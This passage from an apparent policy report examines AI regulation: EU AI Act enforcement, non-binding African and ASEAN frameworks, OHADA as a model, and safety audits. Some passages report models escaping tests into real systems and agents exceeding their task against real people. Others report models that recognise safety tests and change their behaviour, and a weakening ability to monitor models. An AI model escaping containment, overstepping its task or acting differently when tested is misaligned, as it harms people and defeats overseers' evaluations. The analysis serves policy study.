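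By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies.

This record is hard to judge. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that can survive in court, and the Office sent its first questions within about three weeks. But the Hugging Face incident happened before the powers began, and by early December the Commission had only asked questions about it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls information requests necessary but insufficient, which seems right, because the Office learns from them only how a company says it protects its models. The Office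 will have to test the protection, or pay somebody else to, to find out whether it works.

### Problems in the text and missing institutions

It is unclear whether the Act covers the two accidents, and more staff would not settle the question. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their tests away from outside systems, but the models reached real ones. The drafters don't seem to have planned for a laboratory test that accidentally turns into a real attack.

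The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. These duties would mean little if a developer could ignore everything a model did before its release, which gives the Commission an argument for reading the law broadly. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product law, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He thinks it is unclear how the Office can use its powers over a model before then.

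The answer may differ between the companies' models. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, its flagship at the time. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on the exemption than if it had tested only an unreleased model. The Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU. A fine would probably bring the question before the EU courts in Luxembourg, which might take years to give a final answer.

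The Act's duties for general-purpose models also took effect a year before the Commission's power to fine. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The duty to report was already in force, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August, and OpenAI could argue that the Commission still cannot punish a failure from before that date. The delay helped willing companies prepare, but it made the reports nearly voluntary.

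Denmark's missing complaints office is a different sort of failure, because the EU text was clear and Denmark had a year's notice beyond the deadline for naming authorities. The small teams at the AI Office and the shortage of people qualified to certify AI are failures of the same sort. Governments can fix these problems with money, appointments and time, without amending the Act.

The standards bodies were late, but the legislators had also set a start date for the high-risk duties without making sure that the standards would exist by then. The Commission's first proposal would have linked the start of the duties to the standards being ready, with the duties beginning by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products. Regulation 2026/1744 drops the link and keeps the two dates, so it again sets a start without making sure that the standards will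 be ready.

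## Attempts at common AI rules in Africa and other regions

No African organisation has an AI law like the EU's. Several have published strategies, guidelines and declarations, and press reports tend to describe all of these as frameworks that countries have "adopted", so readers can easily overestimate what they require.

A strategy sets out what governments plan to do, and guidance recommends conduct to officials or companies, but neither creates a duty that a judge could apply. Model laws and most treaties bind companies only through national law, whereas directly applicable law binds them without national legislation.

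Besides the EU's law, the table includes two efforts outside Africa, one by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and one by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

| Form | AI example | States | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | African Union, 2024 | 55 | Nobody |
| Strategy | West African Economic and Monetary Union, due in 2027 | 8 | Nobody |
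| Guidance | Guidelines for six French-speaking West African states, 2026 | 6 | Nobody |
| Guidance | ASEAN guides, 2024 and 2025 | 11 | Nobody |
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Those that ratify | Other parties, through diplomacy; national bodies, under national law |
| Directly applicable law | EU AI Act | 27 | National authorities, the European Commission and the courts |

Southern Africa's experience with data protection suggests how a model law on AI might fare. The Southern African Development Community published a model data-protection law in 2013, with help from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Zambia and Zimbabwe passed data-protection acts only in 2021, and each wrote its own text.

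### What African governments have agreed

The broadest effort is the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024). It encourages, but does not require, the Union's 55 members to use AI for development, build skills and computing power, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate with one another.

Few African states have filled the gap with their own laws. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) cites an index of responsible AI in which 79.5% of the governance indicators for Africa have no legal framework behind them. Regulators still have some powers under existing laws. In Senegal, for example, which has had a data-protection law since 2008, the data authority can act if an AI company misuses personal data.

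The guidelines for Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal sound more like a shared law. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led the work and announced the result on 6 July 2026, alongside a United Nations meeting on AI. The guidelines contain seven principles, including transparency and digital sovereignty, and five priorities: data governance, inclusion, training, local innovation and regional cooperation.

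It is less clear who adopted the guidelines. AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* says the six countries did, but AI4D is the development programme that supported Niyel's work. The same article also reports that researchers and technical experts wrote the text with directors-general from the six digital ministries. Senegal submitted the guidelines to the ITU in August, and the summary in the ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026) says the governments "co-developed" them with research and regional institutions.

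Neither account mentions a signature, a parliamentary vote or a ratification. A director-general cannot normally commit a state to a treaty without written authority from the government. The guidelines therefore appear to have the support of senior officials in six countries but not to bind any of those countries. AI4D calls them "a starting point".

Members of parliament are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 Niyel held a three-day workshop in Dakar for members from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal, who reviewed their countries' laws for gaps. allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes Aliou Sène, who chairs a committee of Senegal's National Assembly, as saying members had to understand AI before legislating.

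The West African Economic and Monetary Union (UEMOA in French) plans to adopt an AI strategy in 2027. It has the same eight members as the monetary union that wrote the uniform banking law. According to aDakar's *L’UEMOA prépare une stratégie régionale de l’intelligence artificielle pour 2027* (2026), UEMOA opened consultants' bids for the preparatory study on 11 September 2026 and expected to approve the finished study by the end of the year, which is a tight schedule for a plan with full costings.

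UEMOA's strategy is to cover regulation and ethics, computing infrastructure, education, and innovation. It also provides for a regional AI academy and an innovation fund. The head of UEMOA's Commission, Abdoulaye Diop, said the strategy would build on those of Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, according to Xinhua's *Burkina Faso hosts UEMOA forum on AI-powered digital economy* (2026).

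The International Organisation of La Francophonie, which brings together French-speaking countries, has also held a digital governance forum in Geneva, as Whitehead (2026) reported on 1 September in *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum*. His headline describes French-speaking Africa as building a "fourth AI rulebook". "Rulebook" is too strong a word, since Afnic (2025), which manages France's internet addresses, had described a forum of this kind the previous December as a way to strengthen French-speaking countries' voice in international debates.

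In November the Francophonie's leaders met in Phnom Penh and adopted three documents, none of them solely about AI. OIF's *Déclaration de Phnom Penh* (2026) has four points on AI, which call for keeping humans at the centre, paying creators fairly and improving data from French-speaking countries. Xinhua's *Francophonie Summit wraps up in Cambodia, adopts 3 key outcome documents* (2026) reports that one of the other two documents covers crises and the other cultural heritage.

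### Overlapping memberships

| State | OHADA | UEMOA | Six-state guidelines | ECOWAS | Francophonie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burkina Faso | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left | Left |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guinea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guinea-Bissau | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mali | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left | Left |
| Niger | Yes | Yes | No | Left | Left |
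| Senegal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Togo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six states that took part in the Niyel guidelines will also come under UEMOA's strategy, but Guinea will not. Guinea-Bissau, Niger and Togo are in UEMOA but took no part in the guidelines. All nine states belong to the African Union, so its strategy also covers them.

Parliamentarians from ten West African countries also adopted a declaration on digital governance in Abuja in May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *West African parliamentarians adopted Declaration on Digital Governance in West Africa*. A year later, data-protection authorities from 24 African countries agreed on a plan for 2026 to 2030 (Njoya, 2026, *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity*). In July 2026 Cameroon, another OHADA member, became one of 29 founding members of WAICO, a new intergovernmental organisation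 for coordinating AI policy. China, Russia and Brazil are also founders, according to Cameroon's telecommunications regulator (ART, 2026).

The six-state guidelines and UEMOA's plans overlap even more in subject than in membership. Both cover data governance, training and local innovation, but neither includes testing powerful models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents among its priorities.

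None of these texts is binding, so they cannot yet put a company under conflicting duties. The main burden is probably on officials' time. Burkina Faso's digital minister, Aminata Zerbo, endorsed the six-state guidelines and spoke at the opening of UEMOA's digital forum eight days after they were announced. A country with few AI specialists has to send the same people to most of these meetings. Conflicting duties would become more likely if UEMOA and ECOWAS each turned their plans into law, because five of the nine states belong to both.

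### Checking the readiness scores

In making its case for a common strategy, UEMOA points out that its members average 31.5 out of 100 on an index of government AI readiness, against 47 worldwide, according to aDakar. The index comes from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. It combines 69 indicators for 195 countries to estimate how far a government can use AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026).

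The country figures published with these averages cannot all be right, because a higher score does not always match a better rank when the West African figures are compared with those that Crédit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, took from the same edition.

| Country | Score | World rank | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 57.53 | 51 | Crédit Libanais |
| Senegal | 46.10 | 97 | aDakar |
| Lebanon | 34.38 | 113 | Crédit Libanais |
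| Benin | 34.00 | 89 | aDakar |
| Niger | 26.00 | 186 | aDakar |
| Guinea-Bissau | 23.50 | 194 | aDakar |
| Djibouti | 23.14 | 153 | Crédit Libanais |
| Yemen | 13.74 | 191 | Crédit Libanais |

Benin's score is twelve points lower than Senegal's, so Benin cannot rank above it. Based on the Lebanese bank's figures, Benin, Niger and Guinea-Bissau should rank between 114th and 152nd.

Oxford Insights replaced its December 2025 report in January 2026, but the new version probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. It ranks Nigeria 70th, and The Frontier's *Nigeria ranked 72nd on 2025 Global Govt AI Readiness Index* (2026) puts it only two places lower. Someone may have combined one year's index scores with another year's ranks.

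The average of 31.5 is at least arithmetically possible. The four published scores add up to 129.6, so the other four members would need to average

(8 × 31.5 − 129.6) / 4 = 30.6

But if the ranks are right and the scores are wrong, the average is probably wrong too. Until someone recalculates both averages from Oxford Insights' own table, they are best treated as UEMOA's figures. Even correct averages would be only a rough guide to whether a state could enforce AI safety rules, because the index also counts things like computing capacity and online public services.

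### Could OHADA pass an act on AI?

OHADA includes all nine states in the membership table, and a Uniform Act would bind developers directly. Its ministers would first have to add AI to the subjects in its treaty. In Bangui in March 2001, they added seven subjects this way: competition, banking, intellectual property, non-commercial partnerships, cooperatives, contracts and evidence. Only cooperatives has received its own Uniform Act, in 2010, so adding AI to the list would be a small step towards an actual law.

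OHADA's current act on general commercial law also dates from 2010 and does not mention AI, but it does cover some digital trade. A business can prove a commercial transaction against a trader by electronic means, and the trade register can accept electronic documents and signatures that meet certain technical conditions.

The act's sales rules cover goods that one business sells to another. If the bakery in Lomé had bought an oven whose AI controller let it overheat, these rules would apply as they would to any other faulty oven. If the bakery instead paid a monthly fee for an online AI system that forecasts demand for bread, it would probably be buying a service, and national contract law would largely decide whether it could claim for a bad forecast. The act does not require the developer in either case to test its system before release, report accidents or allow an outside audit.

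There is no public sign that OHADA is drafting an act on AI. None of its eleven Uniform Acts covers AI, and in July 2026 its ministers worked on funding, appointments and internal rules. The ministers could borrow definitions from the EU AI Act, much as the early Uniform Acts drew on French law. Enforcement would be harder to borrow because OHADA has no office that supervises companies, so each state would have to appoint a regulator. The CCJA could hear disputes between companies about the act, but not appeals against criminal penalties.

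UEMOA looks like a more promising route, at least for its eight members. Under its treaty, the Council of Ministers can pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, and measures to harmonise national laws need only a two-thirds majority, or six of the eight votes. If each government independently had a 90% chance of approving a text, the text would have a 96% chance of getting six votes in UEMOA and a 17% chance of unanimous approval by OHADA's seventeen members.

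UEMOA also has some experience as a regulator. Its common competition regulation took effect in January 2003, and its Commission can investigate and fine companies. The Commission could in principle enforce AI rules in the same way, but it would need technical staff. A UEMOA regulation would also leave out nine OHADA members, including Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

If UEMOA chose a directive instead, each state would have to write its own law. UEMOA reviews every year how far its members have carried out common reforms. The average implementation rate was 77.27% in the 2024 review, up from 75.91% a year earlier (UEMOA, 2025). This is respectable, but it covers many kinds of reform and does not show whether states carried out the difficult ones. UEMOA has not announced an AI regulation or directive, and its strategy may turn out to be mostly about investment and training.

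### ASEAN's voluntary guidance

In February 2023, ASEAN's digital ministers agreed to write an AI guide, and they published it a year later. A supplement on generative AI followed in January 2025. The guide is for companies and other organisations that develop or use AI for non-military purposes. It recommends, for example, that they decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. It also includes a risk-assessment template.

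This makes it more practical for a company than the six-state guidelines, which are mainly for governments writing AI policy. But both are voluntary. If a bank in Manila claimed to follow the ASEAN guide and then let a credit-scoring system run without supervision, no ASEAN body could investigate. A customer would need to show that the bank had broken Philippine law, such as the rules on personal data or consumer protection. ASEAN has no court that companies or individuals can use, and its members have hardly ever used its procedure for trade disputes between governments.

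Supporters of this approach can point out that ASEAN's members range from Singapore, which has a large AI industry and had already published its own framework, to Laos and Myanmar. A binding text would have taken longer and might have required very little. The drawback is that national laws can diverge. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, while most other members still relied on guidance and older laws. A company that follows the ASEAN guide therefore cannot assume it complies with Vietnamese law.

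### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe chose a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. By mid-2025, others including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine had also signed. No African state had signed by then, and no signatory had ratified it, though this may have changed since. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

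The convention requires each party to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when it uses AI. Governments must have ways to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, give people a remedy when a system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention is closer to AI safety law than anything the African organisations have agreed, but it has large exceptions. It doesn't cover defence, and parties don't have to apply it to national security. Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. In March 2024, while governments were still negotiating, the EU's data-protection supervisor warned that the draft was too general and largely declaratory.

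Monitoring relies mostly on reports. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. It must also set up or name an independent body at home to oversee compliance. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they are supposed to negotiate, and no court has compulsory jurisdiction over the dispute.

A developer could still face a regulator in a country that had turned the convention into national law. The EU's AI Act already provides for regulators and fines for many of the same risks. Elsewhere, the outcome would depend on the powers each government gave its regulator.

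People in the Council of Europe's member states can also bring complaints about AI to the European Court of Human Rights under the much older European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2023 the court ruled under that convention that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester whom police had tracked down in the Moscow metro, apparently with facial recognition. The court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States, which could join the AI convention without accepting the court.

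## Whether the record of business law carries over to AI safety rules and audits

In January 2024, before the African Union had an AI strategy, the international law firm Mayer Brown suggested that African countries could save regulators and companies money by adopting uniform AI rules. Its *AI Safety Regulation* (2024) concedes that agreements among many states are hard to reach, but says OHADA and the African free trade area "show that it can be done".

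This is one sentence in a short briefing, and its authors didn't set out to defend it at length. Written out in full, the argument needs something like the following steps:

1. OHADA produced uniform business law in seventeen states.
2. It succeeded because of its design, in which ministers adopt directly applicable texts and a shared court has the last word on them.
3. AI safety rules resemble business law in the respects that made this design work.
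4. A similar design would therefore give many states common AI rules that work.

The free trade area doesn't add much, because it mainly commits governments to lower tariffs and open their markets, and they still write most of their own business law.

### The case for universal rules

Mayer Brown argues that common rules are achievable. Nduka (2026) argues in *Taming Intelligence* that the world needs them, however hard they are to achieve. Nduka teaches law in Nigeria, an English-speaking country outside OHADA.

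Nduka argues that if national rules differ, companies will move to the countries with the weakest ones, and governments will weaken their own rules to attract them. Some countries would become AI havens, much like tax havens. Strict countries would suffer too, because a deepfake or an AI-powered cyberattack can come from anywhere. Poorer countries could become testing grounds for experimental systems. A common minimum standard would stop governments from weakening their rules to compete for companies.

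How far this is true depends on when a rule applies. A tax haven is useful because a company can book its profits there and sell its products elsewhere. If an AI rule applies wherever a product is on sale, as most of the EU's rules do, a developer gains little by moving its offices. Moving helps it much more if the danger arises before any sale, for example when a model escapes from a test, because its home country's law may then be the only one that clearly applies. The case for universal rules is therefore strongest for training and testing, which a regional regime with no major developers can hardly reach. Nduka's evidence that companies relocate is also thin, since it consists of a blog post, with no example of a company that has moved.

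Nduka acknowledges that governments guard their sovereignty, that the United States, China and Russia are rivals, that poorer states lack experts, and that the largest AI companies have more power than many governments. The suggested remedies, such as inclusive dialogue and adaptable frameworks, look weak against such large obstacles. OHADA's founders didn't have to persuade any rival great powers, so their success is poor evidence that a worldwide regime is possible.

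Nduka's list of subjects that most urgently need uniform rules includes facial recognition, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and automated decisions in fields such as health care. It doesn't include testing the most capable models before release. Even people who want universal AI rules may agree less than they seem to about what the rules should cover.

### What OHADA achieved, and how much its design explains

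A sceptic can accept that OHADA's Uniform Acts are the same in every member state but still doubt that they function as law. Perhaps half of the region's output comes from informal businesses that mostly ignore them, and nobody has shown that they raised investment.

This objection would seriously weaken a claim that OHADA made its members richer, but Mayer Brown claims much less. Seventeen governments adopted the same company statute, and one court has the final say on it. Informality also matters less for AI rules, because AI developers are registered companies with lawyers. Still, the objection limits what "it can be done" means. OHADA is evidence that many states can adopt a common text, but it does not show that the text would make AI systems safer.

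It is harder to say how much the design contributed. The founding states may simply have had an easy task, because most had inherited French commercial law and all used a currency tied to France's.

The same eight West African governments were far slower to enact banking law state by state than to revise company law through OHADA. This answers part of the objection, because their shared history can't explain the difference.

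But OHADA's drafts on contracts and labour went through the same procedure, with the same governments, and never became law. So the subject mattered as well as the design. The argument depends mostly on whether AI safety rules are similar enough to company law, and there are at least four reasons to doubt that they are.

### Nobody may notice a breach

OHADA can manage without inspectors because unpaid creditors enforce its rules by suing. A bakery that is owed a refund, for example, knows when the money hasn't arrived and will go to court at its own expense.

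Suppose instead that a developer skips a required test of whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Nobody loses money that day. Customers can't tell that the test never took place, and the model may never cause any harm. If the test costs €5 million and the fine for skipping it is €100 million, a developer that cares only about money will run the test if the chance of getting caught is above 5%. If the regulator catches only one skipped test in fifty, breaking the rule is cheaper:

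2% × €100 million = €2 million

But business law isn't entirely private. OHADA's company statute already requires public limited companies to have outside auditors check their accounts, and UEMOA's Commission can investigate and fine companies that restrict competition. The member states therefore have some experience of checking companies without waiting for a lawsuit. But those auditors work from a common accounting standard, and AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. OHADA also has no regulator of its own, which weakens the analogy considerably, although states could set one up.

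### The developers are elsewhere

Companies with cases before the CCJA typically have a shop, a bank account or a director in a member state. The companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China, and their home governments can decide who gets to examine them.

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute is a government body that usually tests leading models before release. A US official explained to Politico that the developers were American companies. The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of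 AI models* (2026).

The episode was short, and all accounts of it come from unnamed officials. But it fits earlier reporting. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain is a close American ally with an experienced testing institute, but it depends on the developers' cooperation for early access. A regulator in Abidjan or Lomé would have much less bargaining power.

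The best reply is that a common rule gives small states more leverage. Suppose a developer makes €3 million a year in each of seventeen states, and an audit requirement costs €20 million a year to meet. If only one state imposes it, the developer will leave that state. If all seventeen impose it and accept the same audit, the developer would lose €51 million a year by leaving, so it will probably stay. But if each state requires its own €20 million audit, the developer will leave all seventeen.

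This is a better argument for uniformity than most of those made for OHADA, whose members wanted to attract investors, not pressure them. It assumes that no government will accept a private deal from the developer. It also applies only to products the developer wants to sell in the region, so it gives seventeen African states no leverage over a model that an American company uses only internally.

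### The rules go out of date

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for AI safety audits. It defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. OHADA's statutes have gone a median of seventeen years between versions, so a test named in a statute could remain compulsory long after it had stopped measuring anything useful.

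Commercial statutes deal with change by using general words. For example, a buyer's duty to complain within "a reasonable time" has not needed updating for online shopping. A duty to test AI systems for serious dangers with the best available methods might last just as long.

General wording leaves developers unsure exactly which test to run, and a shared court may take years to settle the question. The EU tried to solve this with technical standards, but most of those are late. Still, the pace of change is mainly a reason to keep details out of a common statute, and only a weak reason not to have one. Of the four differences, this one seems the easiest to manage.

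### The harm comes before the judgment

A court can remedy a late payment reasonably well. If the dealer in Dakar refunds the bakery two years late, with interest, the bakery recovers most of what it lost. But a court can't undo a patient's death or the disclosure of a company's secrets.

AI systems can also cause harm while careful people are testing them. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its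 testing by 1 October, in less time than a typical court would need to schedule a hearing.

Courts can still help prevent harm, because developers behave more carefully if they expect to pay for damage, and national judges can issue urgent orders. But liability deters a company less if the damage could exceed the value of everything it owns, and an urgent order helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

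*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews, divides the oversight of AI into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A shared court is relevant mostly to the investigations. OHADA's record is useful for writing and interpreting a common duty, but it offers little guidance on auditing or monitoring.

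### What a safety audit needs

An auditor first needs access to the model and the developer's records. Questioning a public chatbot won't reveal whether the developer ignored a worrying result or keeps a more dangerous version for its own staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the model's internal workings, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview employees. Some of this material would be worth stealing, so they suggest that a few members of the audit team read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

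Second, the auditor needs a stated standard. "Is this model safe?" is so vague that two auditors could interpret it differently. It is much better to ask whether the developer tested for the dangers named in its own safety policy and followed that policy when a test went badly, although a developer with a weak policy can then pass easily.

The auditors also have to be qualified and independent. Few people understand all of machine learning, computer security and company governance, so several organisations may have to share one audit. Independence is harder to ensure because the developer usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an auditor. They also propose an accreditation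 programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the firms auditing listed companies.

Finally, somebody has to act on the audit's result. If an auditor finds that a model is easy to steal and the developer releases it anyway, the audit has achieved very little. A regulator could block the release, an insurer could refuse cover, or a hospital could decline to buy the model.

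Audits also differ in how much they establish. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. The next level requires more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the lowest level is the best anyone does now and the top two aren't yet feasible. So if a certificate shows only that a model "passed", a regulator in another country can't tell how thorough the audit was.

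Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, certify products or insure AI companies, all of which would gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't make them wrong, and they can point to pre-release tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed.

### Six companies and their auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that set no deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

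Each company will also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 December it must announce how it will introduce controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

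| What an audit needs | What the six companies have promised |
|---|---|
| Access to the model and records | Nothing specific |
| A stated standard | Minimum internal standards, due a month after the auditor |
| Qualified and independent auditors | An external auditor; no accreditation |
| Someone who acts on the result | A review by a committee of the company's own board |

The deadlines are in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has a standard for the auditor to apply. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is also no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore keep every promise on the list and still have no audit result a year later.

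The commitments are still useful because they cover several of the leading developers and will give the auditors experience that hardly anybody has today. A group of smaller states might find it easier to require copies of these auditors' reports than to demand access to the models. But those states would be relying on standards that the companies wrote after talks with a single government.

### Models that suspect a test

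Audits that rely on tests depend on a model behaving much the same in tests as with real users. This is becoming a less safe assumption. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a brief summary of another outlet's report. A model that recognises a test may give the answers its testers expect.

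A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose one model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones provided they don't recognise it. Safe models always pass. Among the models that pass, only about 1% are dangerous:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test nine times in ten and then behave well. The test catches only 9% of them, so 91% pass:

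(0.1 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) ≈ 0.092

The auditor has done the same work, but a pass now lowers the risk only from 10% to about 9%.

OpenAI's statement doesn't mean that things are this bad, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It also matters how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, since a model that always thinks it is being tested can't save its bad behaviour for real users. Auditors would need to compare how often the model is suspicious in tests and in ordinary use, and to check whether its behaviour changes when it is.

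Car regulators have dealt with a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. One EU state's approval was enough to sell a car in all the others, so a misleading test result in one state affected the whole market. Researchers uncovered the trick by measuring emissions on the road, and American regulators made it public in September 2015. In December 2020, after most of the pollution had happened, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software was illegal, in answer to questions from a French judge.

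Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can identify a likely test without being programmed to. The AI equivalent of measuring emissions on the road is monitoring a model in use, often with a second model that reads its reasoning and actions. This monitoring is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than Britain's institute had expected.

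### A certificate that one state refuses

Suppose Senegal and Cameroon belong to a seventeen-state AI regime in which every member must accept certificates from any auditor that another member has accredited. An auditor accredited in Senegal certifies a medical chatbot from a developer in California. Cameroon's regulator refuses the certificate because the developer has updated the model since the audit and because the auditor's report shows that the model often identified the prompts as a possible test.

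Cameroon's caution is understandable. If each member has a 95% chance of supervising its auditors properly, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one member does it badly is

1 − 0.95^17 ≈ 0.58

A developer chooses which member state its auditor comes from, so it may choose a careless one. If an auditor in Senegal issued the certificate, for example, Cameroon couldn't tell from it whether Senegal was careless.

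Without a common regime, Cameroon would not have to recognize the certificate, and the developer would have to pay for a second audit or leave Cameroon. A common statute and a final-appeal court like the CCJA would let the developer challenge the refusal in Cameroon's courts and then appeal to the shared court.

The shared court could handle the complaint about the update fairly well. It would have to decide whether the statute requires a new certificate after a significant change, and whether this change was significant. Courts routinely answer such questions, and Cameroon would have a good chance of winning on this point.

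The complaint that the model suspected it was being tested is much harder to resolve. If suspicion alone invalidated a test, many of the newest models might never get a valid certificate, but if it never did, a certificate could rest on tests that reveal almost nothing. The judges would need to know whether the model behaved differently when it was suspicious, and a court like the CCJA has no engineers to help them interpret the evidence. In a preliminary-reference system, the shared court would explain when a state may refuse a certificate, and a Cameroonian judge would have to apply that explanation with even less technical help.

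Getting evidence is also a problem. The auditor's file is in Dakar, and Senegal's authority can demand it by threatening to withdraw the accreditation. The model is in California, where neither Senegal nor Cameroon has any authority. The developer might let Cameroon's experts test the model, but the US government might ask it not to. Cameroon can put pressure on the developer mainly by keeping the chatbot out of its hospitals.

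The rule on whether a product stays on sale during the case may therefore matter more than the judgment. If the chatbot stays on sale, Cameroonian patients face the risk for perhaps a year and a half, judging by the ECOWAS Court's backlog. If it has to come off the market, any regulator can block a foreign product by raising a doubt, and the duty to accept certificates means very little. In either case, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the court rules, so the ruling would help only with later disputes.

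If the chatbot stays on sale and a patient in Douala dies after following its advice, the family might sue the auditor, which is at least based in Africa. An EU case suggests how uncertain their claim would be. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP, a breast implant manufacturer, had been filling its implants with industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU. A German patient sued the certifier, and in February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the implants, although they had to act on signs of trouble. It left certifiers' liability to patients up to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 French appeal courts found that the same certifier had been negligent.

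## Design choices for an AI regime shared by many states

Governments that wanted to prevent a dispute like the one between Senegal and Cameroon would need to agree how much the common rules cover, who may change them, who checks the developers, who hears appeals and who pays. They would have to settle these questions before choosing any test for a chatbot, and the answers depend on one another. If one regulator covered the whole region, for instance, no state would need to trust another state's certificates.

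### A narrow audit duty or a full AI code

A narrow regime might require developers of powerful models only to get an outside audit before release and to report serious incidents. A full code like the EU AI Act would also cover hiring software, deepfakes, emotion recognition and much else. Under the narrow regime, a job applicant rejected by faulty software could rely only on national law.

The record mostly favours starting with a narrow set of rules. OHADA's governments agreed on company law but never on contracts or labour, and the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover a very wide range of uses.

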